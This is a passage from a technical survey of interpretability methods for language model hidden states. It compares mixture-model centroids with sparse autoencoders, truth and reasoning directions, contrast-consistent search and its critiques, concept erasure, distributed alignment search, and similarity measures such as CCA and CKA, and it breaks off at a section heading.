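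The interpretability tests differed between the two methods. A language model judged each SAE component separately, counting it as interpretable if its published description was relevant to the token in its context. For the MFA's local offset, human annotators looked at the ten activations with the most similar offsets in the same region and the ten with the least similar. They counted the offset as interpretable if the activation shared a concept with the first ten that was absent or much weaker in the other ten.

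The neighbour test is easier to pass because it tests all ten local directions together and doesn't require a description of any of them. Activations with similar offsets are likely to come from similar texts even if no single direction has a clear meaning. An SAE might also do well if annotators compared activations with similar sets of coefficients, and the local directions might do worse if each needed a description that fitted the token.

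Measuring length also favours the MFA. If the centroid has length 9 and the offset has length 3, an interpretable centroid alone gives a score of 75%. Much of the centroid's length may come from the vector common to all activations. SAEs often represent this vector with a learned bias, which the measure does not count as a component.

The comparison supports the conclusion that a person reading an MFA decomposition has two parts to examine, whereas an SAE often produces many components whose descriptions have no obvious connection to the text. The comparison does not establish that the MFA's parts are more than three times as interpretable.

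### Steering towards a region

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the centroids could steer the models. They replaced the activation h with

(1 − α)h + αμₖ

where α is between 0 and 1. The prompt and the ratings for concept and fluency were the same as in the semi-NMF experiments.

On Gemma, the median combined score was about twice that of the SAEs. On Llama, it was about a third higher, although the results at layer 8 were weaker. Asking for the concept in the prompt and a supervised steering method both worked better than either approach. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results.

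In a preliminary test on layer 18 of Gemma, moving the activation towards the centroid gave an average score of 0.24 out of 2, compared with 0.12 for adding the centroid to the activation. The best steering settings reduced fluency somewhat. On Gemma, the MFA's fluency scores were between 0.84 and 0.90, whereas the SAEs' were between 0.97 and 1.00.

The intervention partly replaces an activation with the average activation from texts on a theme. Its success shows that the average contains enough information to evoke the theme. The intervention could also work in a continuous space, where the average of any small neighbourhood might evoke whatever its texts have in common.

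The local directions sometimes had narrower effects than the centroid. In the region for film genres, the centroid made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely. One local direction promoted "fantasy" and "adventure", and another promoted "television" and "series". These are selected examples, and a different rotation of the directions could have produced other groups of words.

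### Separate clusters or a continuous space?

Shafran and colleagues measured the mixtures' reconstruction errors on ten million activations from Wikipedia, and the results offer some evidence on this question. The table compares three methods, with the number of clusters or regions in the column headings.

| Layer | K-means, 1,000 | K-means, 8,000 | K-means, 32,000 | MFA, 1,000 | MFA, 32,000 | SAE |
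|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 6 | 1.530 | 1.265 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma, 18 | 7.629 | 6.622 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
| Llama, 8 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Llama, 22 | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

The paper reports that the SAEs always had lower errors, but its figures include exceptions at layer 8 of Llama and layer 18 of Gemma.

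The k-means error falls by about 5% to 7% each time k doubles, excluding layer 8 of Llama, where rounding hides the trend. The rate is similar from 1,000 to 8,000 clusters and from 8,000 to 32,000. If the activations formed a few thousand tight clusters, the error would fall steeply until k reached that number and slowly afterwards. For data spread continuously over D dimensions, the error should in theory be proportional to k^(−2/D) when k is large, and the measured decline corresponds to a D of roughly 20 to 30. This is evidence against one natural number of clusters between 1,000 and 32,000, but it doesn't prove that the space is continuous, because clusters that contain smaller clusters could produce a similar curve.

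The mixture results support the same conclusion. With 1,000 regions, the mixtures matched or beat k-means with 32,000 clusters at every layer, while using only about a third as many vectors. Members of a region must therefore differ substantially along a few shared directions rather than all lie close to a single point.

Confident assignments do not show that there are gaps between regions. Suppose two equally common regions have a variance of 1 in every direction and centroids 10 apart. On the line between the centroids, the probability of belonging to the first region drops from 99% to 1% over a distance of 0.92. The mixture would therefore assign nearly every activation on that line confidently, even if the activations filled it evenly.

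Some samples contain real gaps. Gupta and colleagues found gaps between weekdays, but all their excerpts ended in the name of a weekday. Broad themes look more continuous, since neighbouring regions often cover the same theme and the number of regions depends on the analyst's choice of K. On this evidence, most boundaries in a large clustering are probably convenient cuts through a continuous space, with some real gaps between particular words.

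An analyst can check for a gap between two neighbouring centroids by projecting new activations onto the line between them and counting how many fall near the middle. Far fewer activations there than near either centroid would indicate a gap. The sample should come from ordinary text, because choosing texts about two distinct subjects could itself create a gap.

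## What do projections fitted to labels show?

A direction fitted to labelled activations is easier to name than a component from PCA or ICA, but different fitting methods can produce very different directions from the same labels.

### Six methods and their questions

Suppose each activation h has a label of 1 or 0. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of classes 1 and 0, and let Σ be the within-class covariance, which describes how activations spread around their own class average.

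| Method | Formula or objective | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | δ = μ₁ − μ₀ | How do the average activations of the classes differ? |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | w = Σ⁻¹δ | Which direction separates the classes best, relative to their spread? |
| Logistic probe | p = σ(w·h + b), with w and b fitted to make the correct labels as probable as possible | How well can a flat boundary predict the label? |
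| PCA on contrast pairs | The unit vector v with the largest variance of v·(h⁺ − h⁻) | What varies most in the difference between two versions of a text? |
| LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) | The smallest linear edit, on average, that makes the class averages equal | What is left without the linear information about the label? |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | A rotation Q such that swapping some coordinates of Qh between texts changes the output as a hypothesis predicts | Which subspace carries a given variable in the computation? |

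The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The vectors h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for two versions of one text, such as a question followed by "Yes" and by "No".

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is equivalent to whitening the activations with the within-class covariance Σ and then taking the difference in class means. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, a logistic probe finds the same direction as LDA given unlimited data.

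With limited data, a probe can fit meaningless labels. A flat boundary can separate 85 activations in 2,560 dimensions under almost any labelling, so a probe should be judged by its accuracy on new examples. In the study of 85 prompts about contradictions and paradoxes, Lee therefore kept all five versions of each case together in either the training data or the test data. A logistic probe distinguished coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 at layer 18, compared with 0.49 to 0.54 for classifiers that used only text length or word and character frequencies. The first two principal components did not cleanly separate the two groups. However, Lee had written every coherent statement as a control for an incoherent one, so the probe may have partly detected whether a statement was a control.

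### Two classes and three directions

In a two-dimensional example, two equally common Gaussian classes have means that differ by δ = (1,1). Both classes have covariance matrix Σ, with variance 4 horizontally, variance 0.25 vertically and no correlation between the coordinates. The separation along a unit vector v is v·δ / √(vᵀΣv), the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation within a class.

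| Method | Direction | Separation in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | (0.998, 0.066) | 0.53 | 61% |
| Difference in means | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.97 | 69% |
| LDA | (0.062, 0.998) | 2.06 | 85% |

PCA follows the large horizontal spread, most of which is unrelated to the classes. The difference in means gives both coordinates equal weight because the means differ equally in both. LDA relies almost entirely on the vertical coordinate, where the same difference of 1 is large compared with a standard deviation of 0.5. The accuracies assume a threshold halfway between the class means.

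### Reading a concept and adding it

Suppose the model represents truth by adding (1,1) to the activations of true statements, and an unrelated feature causes the large horizontal spread. The unrelated feature has the same average in both classes, so it cancels out and the difference in means is exactly (1,1). LDA returns a nearly vertical direction because that direction is best for reading truth while ignoring the other feature. As with the two vectors of an ICA component, the best direction for reading a concept differs from the one along which the model adds it.

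This is Marks and Tegmark's main argument for using the difference in means in interventions. Adding (1,1) to the average false activation turns it into the average true one. Adding about (0.07, 1.06), a step along the LDA direction, changes the LDA score by the same amount. The classifier would then label the activation true, but a later block that relied on the horizontal coordinate would barely respond, because that coordinate had hardly changed.

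The argument depends on the other features being unrelated to the label. If true statements also contained, on average, half a unit more of the horizontal feature, the difference in means would be (1.5, 1), a mixture of the two features. Shafran and colleagues raised this objection when they compared the difference in means with semi-NMF.

The argument doesn't show which direction later blocks read, either. A block that uses information about whether a statement is true also works better if it filters out irrelevant variation, so its weights may resemble the classifier's more than the difference in means.

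### Truth directions

Marks and Tegmark tested these ideas on three Llama 2 models with simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They first copied individual hidden states from a prompt with a true statement into a prompt with a false one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the states that affected the answer included those at the end of the statement and at its full stop, which suggested that the model stores a summary of the statement there. In the two larger models, the first two principal components of the hidden states at these positions separated true statements from false ones.

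The directions sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds of statement separated in the same direction. At layer 12 of the smaller model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were almost at right angles. One explanation is that the model also represents how closely two things are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first statement is true.

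The researchers then tested the directions on statements that they had not used for fitting, about the meanings of Spanish words. They shifted the activations and measured how far the model's answer moved. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones, or the reverse.

| Training texts | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
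|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic probe | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic probe | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

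The difference in means had a much larger effect than the logistic probe in the 13-billion-parameter model, although both methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger model, the difference in means had the larger effect only when turning false to true, and the logistic probe did better in all three true-to-false comparisons in the table.

Part of the gap may come from the size of the intervention. The researchers scaled each vector so that adding it would shift its own probe's output from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. This makes the vector from a logistic probe at most as long as the difference in means. In the two-class example, the lengths are 1.06 for the logistic probe and 1.41 for the difference in means. Comparing vectors of equal length would show how much of the advantage comes from the direction.

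The last two rows of the table are harder to reconcile with a direction that represents only truth. Their training data were passages that ended in a likely or an unlikely word, rather than factual statements. Probes trained on them did worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets, yet their difference in means changed the model's answers considerably. For the Spanish statements, truth correlated at 0.95 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text, so an intervention on probability could have looked like an intervention on truth.

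Earlier truth probes had failed on sentences with the word "not". Training on statements together with their opposites reduced this problem. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers reached more than 95% accuracy on the Spanish statements, which is good evidence of transfer between topics. But the statements were all short and uncontroversial, so the tests cannot distinguish truth from what most people believe.

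In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest how such a direction could arise. They trained a one-layer Transformer on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. Whether the earlier text was true therefore helped predict what came next. The model first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false statements along a line. Experiments on pretrained language models supported this pattern. If this co-occurrence is the main cause, the direction might reflect how reliable a text seems, and it could fail where reliable-looking texts share a false belief.

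### When the first component matches the difference in means

PCA sometimes finds the labelled direction without any labels. If a share π of the activations belongs to class 1, the covariance of the whole sample is

Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ

The second term grows with the square of the distance between the class means. Once it is much larger than the spread within the classes, the first principal component points almost along δ. In the two-class example, the angle between the first principal component and δ is 41 degrees. If the means differed by (10,10) instead of (1,1), the angle would be 2 degrees. The two directions can also coincide at smaller distances if the activations within each class spread most widely along δ.

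In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared questions that require reasoning, such as school mathematics problems, with questions that require recall, such as the capital of a country. They took the activation of the last token in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and computed the difference in means between the two sets at each layer. The first principal component captured most of this difference, so the contrast between the sets was the main source of variation in the sample. In the study of personas by Lu and colleagues, however, the first principal component and the difference in means were similar but clearly distinct.

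Such a match depends on the questions chosen as well as on the model. Adding topics or text formats would increase the spread within each class and could move the labelled direction to a later component, even with the same model.

The match also doesn't show that the labels describe the difference correctly. For the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the researchers asked GPT-4o to score each question from 0 for recall to 1 for reasoning, and counted scores above 0.5 as reasoning. They told it to add 0.5 for numerical values or percentages and 0.3 for each calculation step. The direction may therefore partly distinguish questions with numbers from those without. In Llama 3 8B, the questions' positions along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's scores, but a high correlation would also be expected if both responded to numbers.

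Hong and colleagues then moved activations towards the reasoning side for reasoning questions and towards the recall side for recall questions. Llama's accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K rose from 49.0% to 53.1%, and Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the reasoning questions in MMLU-Pro rose from 29.2% to 44.7%. Some other gains were only about one percentage point, and Mistral's score on a multilingual version of the mathematics problems did not change. The direction can therefore affect performance, but because the researchers chose the strength of the shift on validation data, a random vector tuned the same way would be a useful baseline.

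The researchers also tested the intervention on 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama had answered incorrectly and whose activations lay on the "wrong" side. Accuracy rose from 0% to 21%. This result is weaker than it looks, because accuracy could not fall below 0% and random answers would have raised it to about 10%, with ten options per question.

### Contrast pairs without labels

Labels are hard to get when nobody knows the correct answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a model's knowledge without labels. They turned each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", exactly one of which is true. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", to remove the difference due to the words themselves.

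Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), fits a probe that assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to one. The second prevents the probe from always outputting 0.5, because probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, whereas 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of only 0.01.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a logistic probe trained with labels. Adding wrongly answered questions to the prompt reduced the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "Yes", so the reported accuracy of CCS is that of the more accurate assignment.

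Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it. For example, a probe has zero loss if it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for all others. The proof does not show that a linear probe could learn such a property from real activations, so they also ran experiments.

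One experiment added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On the model Chinchilla 70B, the accuracy of PCA, k-means and CCS at recognising the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. PCA and k-means separated the two words instead, as did CCS from many of its random starting points. The two versions of a prompt in each pair have different answers but the same added word, so a vector that only marked "Banana" would largely cancel in their difference. The activations must therefore also have represented how the word combined with the answer.

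In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In another test, Alice gave no opinion on the final example but had earlier given wrong answers about companies. When the final example was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would be expected to give, while PCA and k-means remained accurate. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. In the test with explicit opinions, they could have detected only whether her word matched the answer at the end of the prompt.

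PCA on the pair differences picks out whichever property shifts them most, as it picked out the simple feature over the complex one in an earlier example. CCS has a different objective, but its answers agreed with those of PCA more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Farquhar and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that PCA was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same weakness. Subtracting the two averages removes the most prominent difference, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

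Contrast pairs can still be useful despite this objection. They remove everything that the two versions share, and a logistic probe trained with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But without labels or another independent test, an analyst cannot tell which difference the method has found.

### Erasing a concept

Researchers can also remove the labelled information and see what the model or a probe can still do. The simplest way is to remove each activation's component along the difference in means, as Hong and colleagues do when they suppress reasoning. *LEACE* (2023) achieves the same equality of class means with a smaller change. The general formula, as given in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), is

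h′ = h − S^(1/2) P S^(−1/2) (h − μ)

where μ and S are the mean and covariance of all activations, and P projects onto the whitened directions that correlate with the label. With two classes there is at most one such direction, and the formula becomes

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

LEACE therefore uses the LDA direction w to estimate how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the difference in means. In the two-class example, the average squared change is 0.97, compared with 2.6 for the simple projection, which also removes much of the unrelated horizontal variation. If every activation's label is known, a version called Oracle LEACE can shift each class to the common mean, which reduces the change to 0.5.

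Once the class means are equal, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if the loss is convex, as it is for logistic probes. A linear predictor can still classify accurately, however. Suppose one class always scores 0, while the other scores −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the other 10%. Both means are zero, but a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced sample correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about measures that only rank examples. Non-linear probes can also use differences in shape or spread that remain after erasure.

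### Swapping a variable between texts

A direction from labelled activations may have no effect on the output. DAS avoids this problem by fitting a subspace to the effects of interventions. The analyst starts with a simple algorithm that the model might implement and picks one of its variables. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes the procedure as a rotation followed by a swap:

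h′ = Qᵀ[(I − D)Qh + DQs]

Here h and s are the activations from two different inputs, Q is a rotation, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to swap and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent adjusts Q until the model's output after the swap matches the algorithm's output after the same change to its variable.

For example, suppose a network stores two numbers, a and b, as (a + b, a − b). One input has a = 1 and b = 3, giving (4, −2), and another has a = 5 and b = 2, giving (7, 3). Replacing either coordinate of the first activation with the second's changes both a and b. After a rotation by 45 degrees, one coordinate depends only on a. Replacing that coordinate instead gives (8, 2) in the original coordinates, the correct activation for a = 5 and b = 3.

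The usual score is the share of swaps on held-out inputs after which the model gives the output the algorithm predicts. The analyst has to try several subspace sizes, although a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size during training.

A perfect score does not prove that the subspace contains only the chosen variable. The original work, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), found perfect alignments for two relations: whether two objects are equal, and whether one word's meaning implies another's (as "dog" implies "animal"). But the subspace for the second relation could be divided into parts that represented the identities of the words. The subspace for equality could not be divided this way, which is stronger evidence that the network represented equality itself.

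### Predicting activations from features

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the usual probe and predict activations from known features, such as the word, its grammatical role or the speaker's identity. Their encoding probe uses ridge regression, which minimises

‖X − YB‖² + α‖B‖²

where each row of Y holds the features of one token, B holds the vectors that the regression assigns to them, and α penalises large entries in B. This has the same form as a factorisation, except that the analyst supplies the coefficients and the method finds only the components. With a single yes-or-no feature, an offset and no penalty, the component is exactly the difference in means.

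The probe measures how much of the variance the features explain. To estimate what one group of features contributes, the researchers remove it, refit the probe and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. This controls for overlap with the other groups. For example, a decoding probe may identify nouns only because it identifies particular words. If grammatical features still improve the prediction when the words are included, they add something beyond word identity.

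Decoding and encoding results can differ greatly for the same activations. In the two-class example, LDA predicts the label with 85% accuracy, but the label explains only 11% of the variance. Shen and colleagues found something similar in a version of the speech model wav2vec2 trained to identify speakers. A decoding probe could still recognise speech sounds in the top layers, but these sounds explained almost none of the variance there once speaker identity was included.

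In the text model BERT and in two versions of wav2vec2, word and grammatical features each contributed independently, and the word features contributed more. The size of that difference is uncertain because the word features had 100 dimensions, far more than the grammatical ones. In the basic wav2vec2 model, using PCA to cut the word features to 25 dimensions left only about 57% of their contribution, and cutting them to 10 left about 29%.

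Comparing the same features across models is safer, because the number of dimensions stays the same. Word and grammatical features contributed more in BERT than in the speech models, and more in the version of wav2vec2 trained to transcribe speech than in the basic version. These comparisons still show only how the activations vary, because the researchers did not change any activations to measure the effect on the output.

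## How are hidden states compared across layers and models?

To find out whether two layers or two models represent text similarly, an analyst compares their activation matrices. Comparing them entry by entry makes no sense, because dimension 5 of one model has no special relation to dimension 5 of another, and the models may have different numbers of dimensions. Even two training runs of the same model usually end up with different axes.

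If two models process the same n texts, row i of each model's hidden-state matrix describes the same text. Researchers have proposed dozens of similarity measures for such pairs of matrices. The measures differ mainly in which changes to the matrices leave the similarity score unaffected.

### Four measures

Let X and Y be the two activation matrices, with the mean of each column subtracted. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction w in the first space and a direction v in the second that maximise the correlation between the scores Xw and Yv. It then finds the next best pair whose scores are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, repeating until the narrower matrix has no dimensions left. The similarity is usually the average of these correlations, ρ₁ to ρₖ. Whitening both matrices and then rotating them into alignment gives the same result, so applying an invertible linear map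 to X or Y doesn't change it.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) proposed SVCCA, which uses an SVD to reduce each matrix to the directions that explain 99% of its variance and then applies CCA to what remains. They considered the discarded directions mostly noise.

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis rotates or reflects X to fit Y as closely as possible and measures the remaining error:

min ‖Y − XQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

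Here Q is the rotation, ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of the singular values. Analysts often scale each matrix first so that its squared entries sum to one, which removes the effect of overall size.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no alignment step. The table XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of texts in the first model, and YYᵀ holds the same for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables, which simplifies to

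CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating a matrix of hidden states leaves the dot products between them unchanged, and scaling the matrix multiplies those dot products by the same number, so neither changes the CKA score.

### One column multiplied by 100

Suppose X has two centred, orthogonal columns of length one, and Y is X with its second column multiplied by 100. Each column of X correlates perfectly with its counterpart in Y, so CCA gives 1. The CKA numerator is 1² + 100² = 10,001 and the denominator is √2 × √(1 + 100⁴) ≈ 14,142, so CKA gives about 0.71.

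| Measure | Changes it ignores | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 |
| SVCCA | Invertible linear maps that do not change which directions it keeps | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, after scaling | Rotation, reflection and overall scaling | 0.76 (0 is identical, 1.41 is the maximum) |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection and overall scaling | 0.71 |

SVCCA gives 1 for a different reason from CCA. It drops the first column of Y, which holds only 0.01% of the variance, and averages over the one remaining pair. The result would be the same if the dropped column contained random noise.

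CKA can also fall much lower under an invertible map. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a case in which CKA equals 2M/(M² + 1), which approaches zero as M grows. The same formula applies if the two columns have squared lengths M and 1 in one matrix and 1 and M in the other. With M = 100, CKA is 0.02, while CCA is still 1.

Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore scale. Raghu and colleagues wanted one that does, because if one column of hidden states is multiplied by 100, the next weight matrix can divide it by 100 and leave the network's output unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CKA for comparing networks, argues that scale is informative. Gradient descent tends to learn along large directions first, and networks trained from different starting weights develop similar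 large principal components. A measure that ignores scale cannot detect this similarity.

### How many texts are enough?

Kornblith and colleagues also proved that a measure unaffected by invertible linear maps can't distinguish between full-rank matrices with at least as many dimensions as rows, because such a map can turn any of them into any other. CCA is one of these measures, so with 2,048 texts and the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, it would give 1 for every pair of layers.

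The bias starts well before that point. For two unrelated Gaussian matrices with n rows and d columns, the average squared canonical correlation is about d/n, or 0.5 when n is twice d.

CKA has a similar but milder problem. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that standard CKA tends towards 1, even for unrelated random matrices, as the number of dimensions (d) grows relative to the number of rows (n). If the variance is spread evenly across dimensions, the expected value is about d/(n + d), which is 0.67 for 4,096 dimensions and 2,048 texts. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the participation ratio replaces d and the bias is smaller. A debiased version of CKA largely corrects it.

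### Matching layers between training runs

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one in the same position. The table shows how often it was for ten image networks and ten Transformer encoders trained to translate. It includes projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to correlations along directions that account for more of the activations.

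| Measure | Image networks | Transformers, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (squared correlations) | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| SVCCA (squared correlations) | 15.1% | 84.7% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |

CKA's reputation for being much better than CCA therefore comes from results on image networks. Sample size probably explains part of the difference, because convolutional layers can have many thousands of neurons, whereas the Transformer sample had 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of dimensions. The results also depended on where the researchers read the activations. When they read them after the scaling step in the normalisation, linear CKA matched 95.6% of the Transformer layers and CCA only 87.8%.

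### From training objectives to current language models

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) used PWCCA to compare models trained to translate, predict the next token or fill in masked tokens. The models had the same architecture, training data and starting weights. Changing the objective affected the representations much more than changing the random starting weights. The translation and masked-token models were closer to each other than to the next-token model, perhaps because both have access to the whole sentence and focus on the current token.

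The change from one layer to the next shrank steadily with depth in the translation model but not in the other two. PWCCA can show that two layers differ but not what information they gain or lose, so Voita and colleagues also grouped five million activations into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information each layer's clusters carried about the input token. The next-token model gradually lost this information. The masked-token model lost some of it and recovered it in the top two layers, where it has to predict the token itself.

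In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer. For each text at each layer, they found the ten texts with the most similar hidden states, then counted how many of these neighbours two layers had in common. Two unrelated layers would share about 0.05 neighbours per text on average.

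Across all pairs of models, layers at similar relative depths were more alike than other layers, and the difference remained significant after accounting for the dependence between adjacent layers. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven neighbours, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. When Wolfram and Schein compared Llama 3.1 70B with the much smaller Mistral 7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of Llama corresponded to a few in Mistral.

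The agreement between models is hard to explain by chance, but it may have simple causes. Many of the neighbours in layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma were texts that ended with a request to follow someone on Twitter, and the researchers used only the last token of each text. The choice of texts also affected the result. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B were similar at all depths on web text, but their later layers differed considerably on prompts that contained instructions. The match between models was weak when one was given English texts and the other German translations.

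Similarity between layers of the same model needs a different interpretation, because each layer starts from the residual stream of the layer before. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) treats high CKA between late layers as evidence that they refine the representation little, not that they leave it unchanged. Training a classifier on each layer's activations can support such a claim. In an image network that Kornblith and colleagues had made too deep, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. The classifiers stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers added little.

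### How to change CKA without changing the output

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that moving some of the activations can make CKA very low even if the network's output stays the same. In the simplest case, they compare a matrix with a copy in which a single activation x has moved a distance c in some direction. As c grows, CKA approaches

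(‖x‖² / average squared length) × √PR / (n − 1)

where PR is the participation ratio of the original matrix. With 10,000 activations, a participation ratio of 100 and an x of typical length, CKA falls from 1 to 0.001, although 9,999 of the activations are identical. If the next layer's weights are at a right angle to the direction of the shift, the output doesn't change at all.

The researchers also considered two classes of activations that a flat boundary separates. Moving one class parallel to the boundary doesn't change the classifier, its accuracy or its margin, but can greatly reduce CKA. They then developed an optimisation procedure that raised or lowered CKA in trained networks with little effect on the networks' behaviour.

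A high CKA score is weaker evidence of similarity when a model has been trained to achieve it. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), for example, trains a compressed copy of the language model Nemotron 3 Nano to have high CKA with the original at all 52 blocks.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong, irrelevant noise in many extra dimensions can also lower the CKA score between otherwise identical representations.

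CKA can also overstate how similar two representations are. Davari and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which removing low-variance principal components hardly affected CKA but significantly reduced the accuracy of probes. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains that CKA is insensitive to these components because a component's influence on it grows with the square of the component's variance, whereas influence on a measure closely related to Procrustes distance grows only in proportion to the variance.

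A single outlier dimension can therefore determine the CKA score almost entirely. Suppose two models each have 768 uncorrelated dimensions. They share one dimension, which has a variance of 800, while the other 767 each have a variance of 1 and are completely unrelated between the models. CKA is then 0.999, although the average canonical correlation is 0.001.

### No measure was best throughout

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity measures on language, image and graph networks, using six tests where there was reason to expect a particular result. For example, models trained on correct labels should be more similar to each other than to models trained on random labels. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph networks.

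The table shows five of the tests for BERT models fine-tuned to recognise the sentiment of film reviews. The output and layer-order rows give rank correlations, and the others score how well each measure separates groups of models. The best possible value is 1 in every row. The Jaccard measure compares sets of nearest neighbours, much like the method of Wolfram and Schein.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | SVCCA | PWCCA | Jaccard |
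|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models give similar outputs | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.47 | −0.32 | 0.54 |
| Separates models by share of random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Separates models by reliance on a shortcut | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Separates models by altered training texts | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Nearby layers are more similar | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

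PWCCA put the layers in perfect order but did worst in the other four tests. The small sample may partly explain the low scores. The researchers used the dataset's validation set, which has 872 sentences, barely more than BERT's 768 dimensions. Voita and colleagues used more than 100,000 tokens with 512 dimensions, so the low scores do not necessarily cast doubt on their results.

Preprocessing also made a large difference. The Procrustes measure in the table scales every matrix to the same size. Without this step, its score for detecting random labels rose from 0.49 to 0.86, which suggests that training on random labels changed the overall size of the activations.

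Apart from the layer-order test, the benchmark covers only last-layer activations of models trained for classification, so its recommendation of CKA for language models is less certain to apply to the middle layers of a chat model.

### What a high or low score supports

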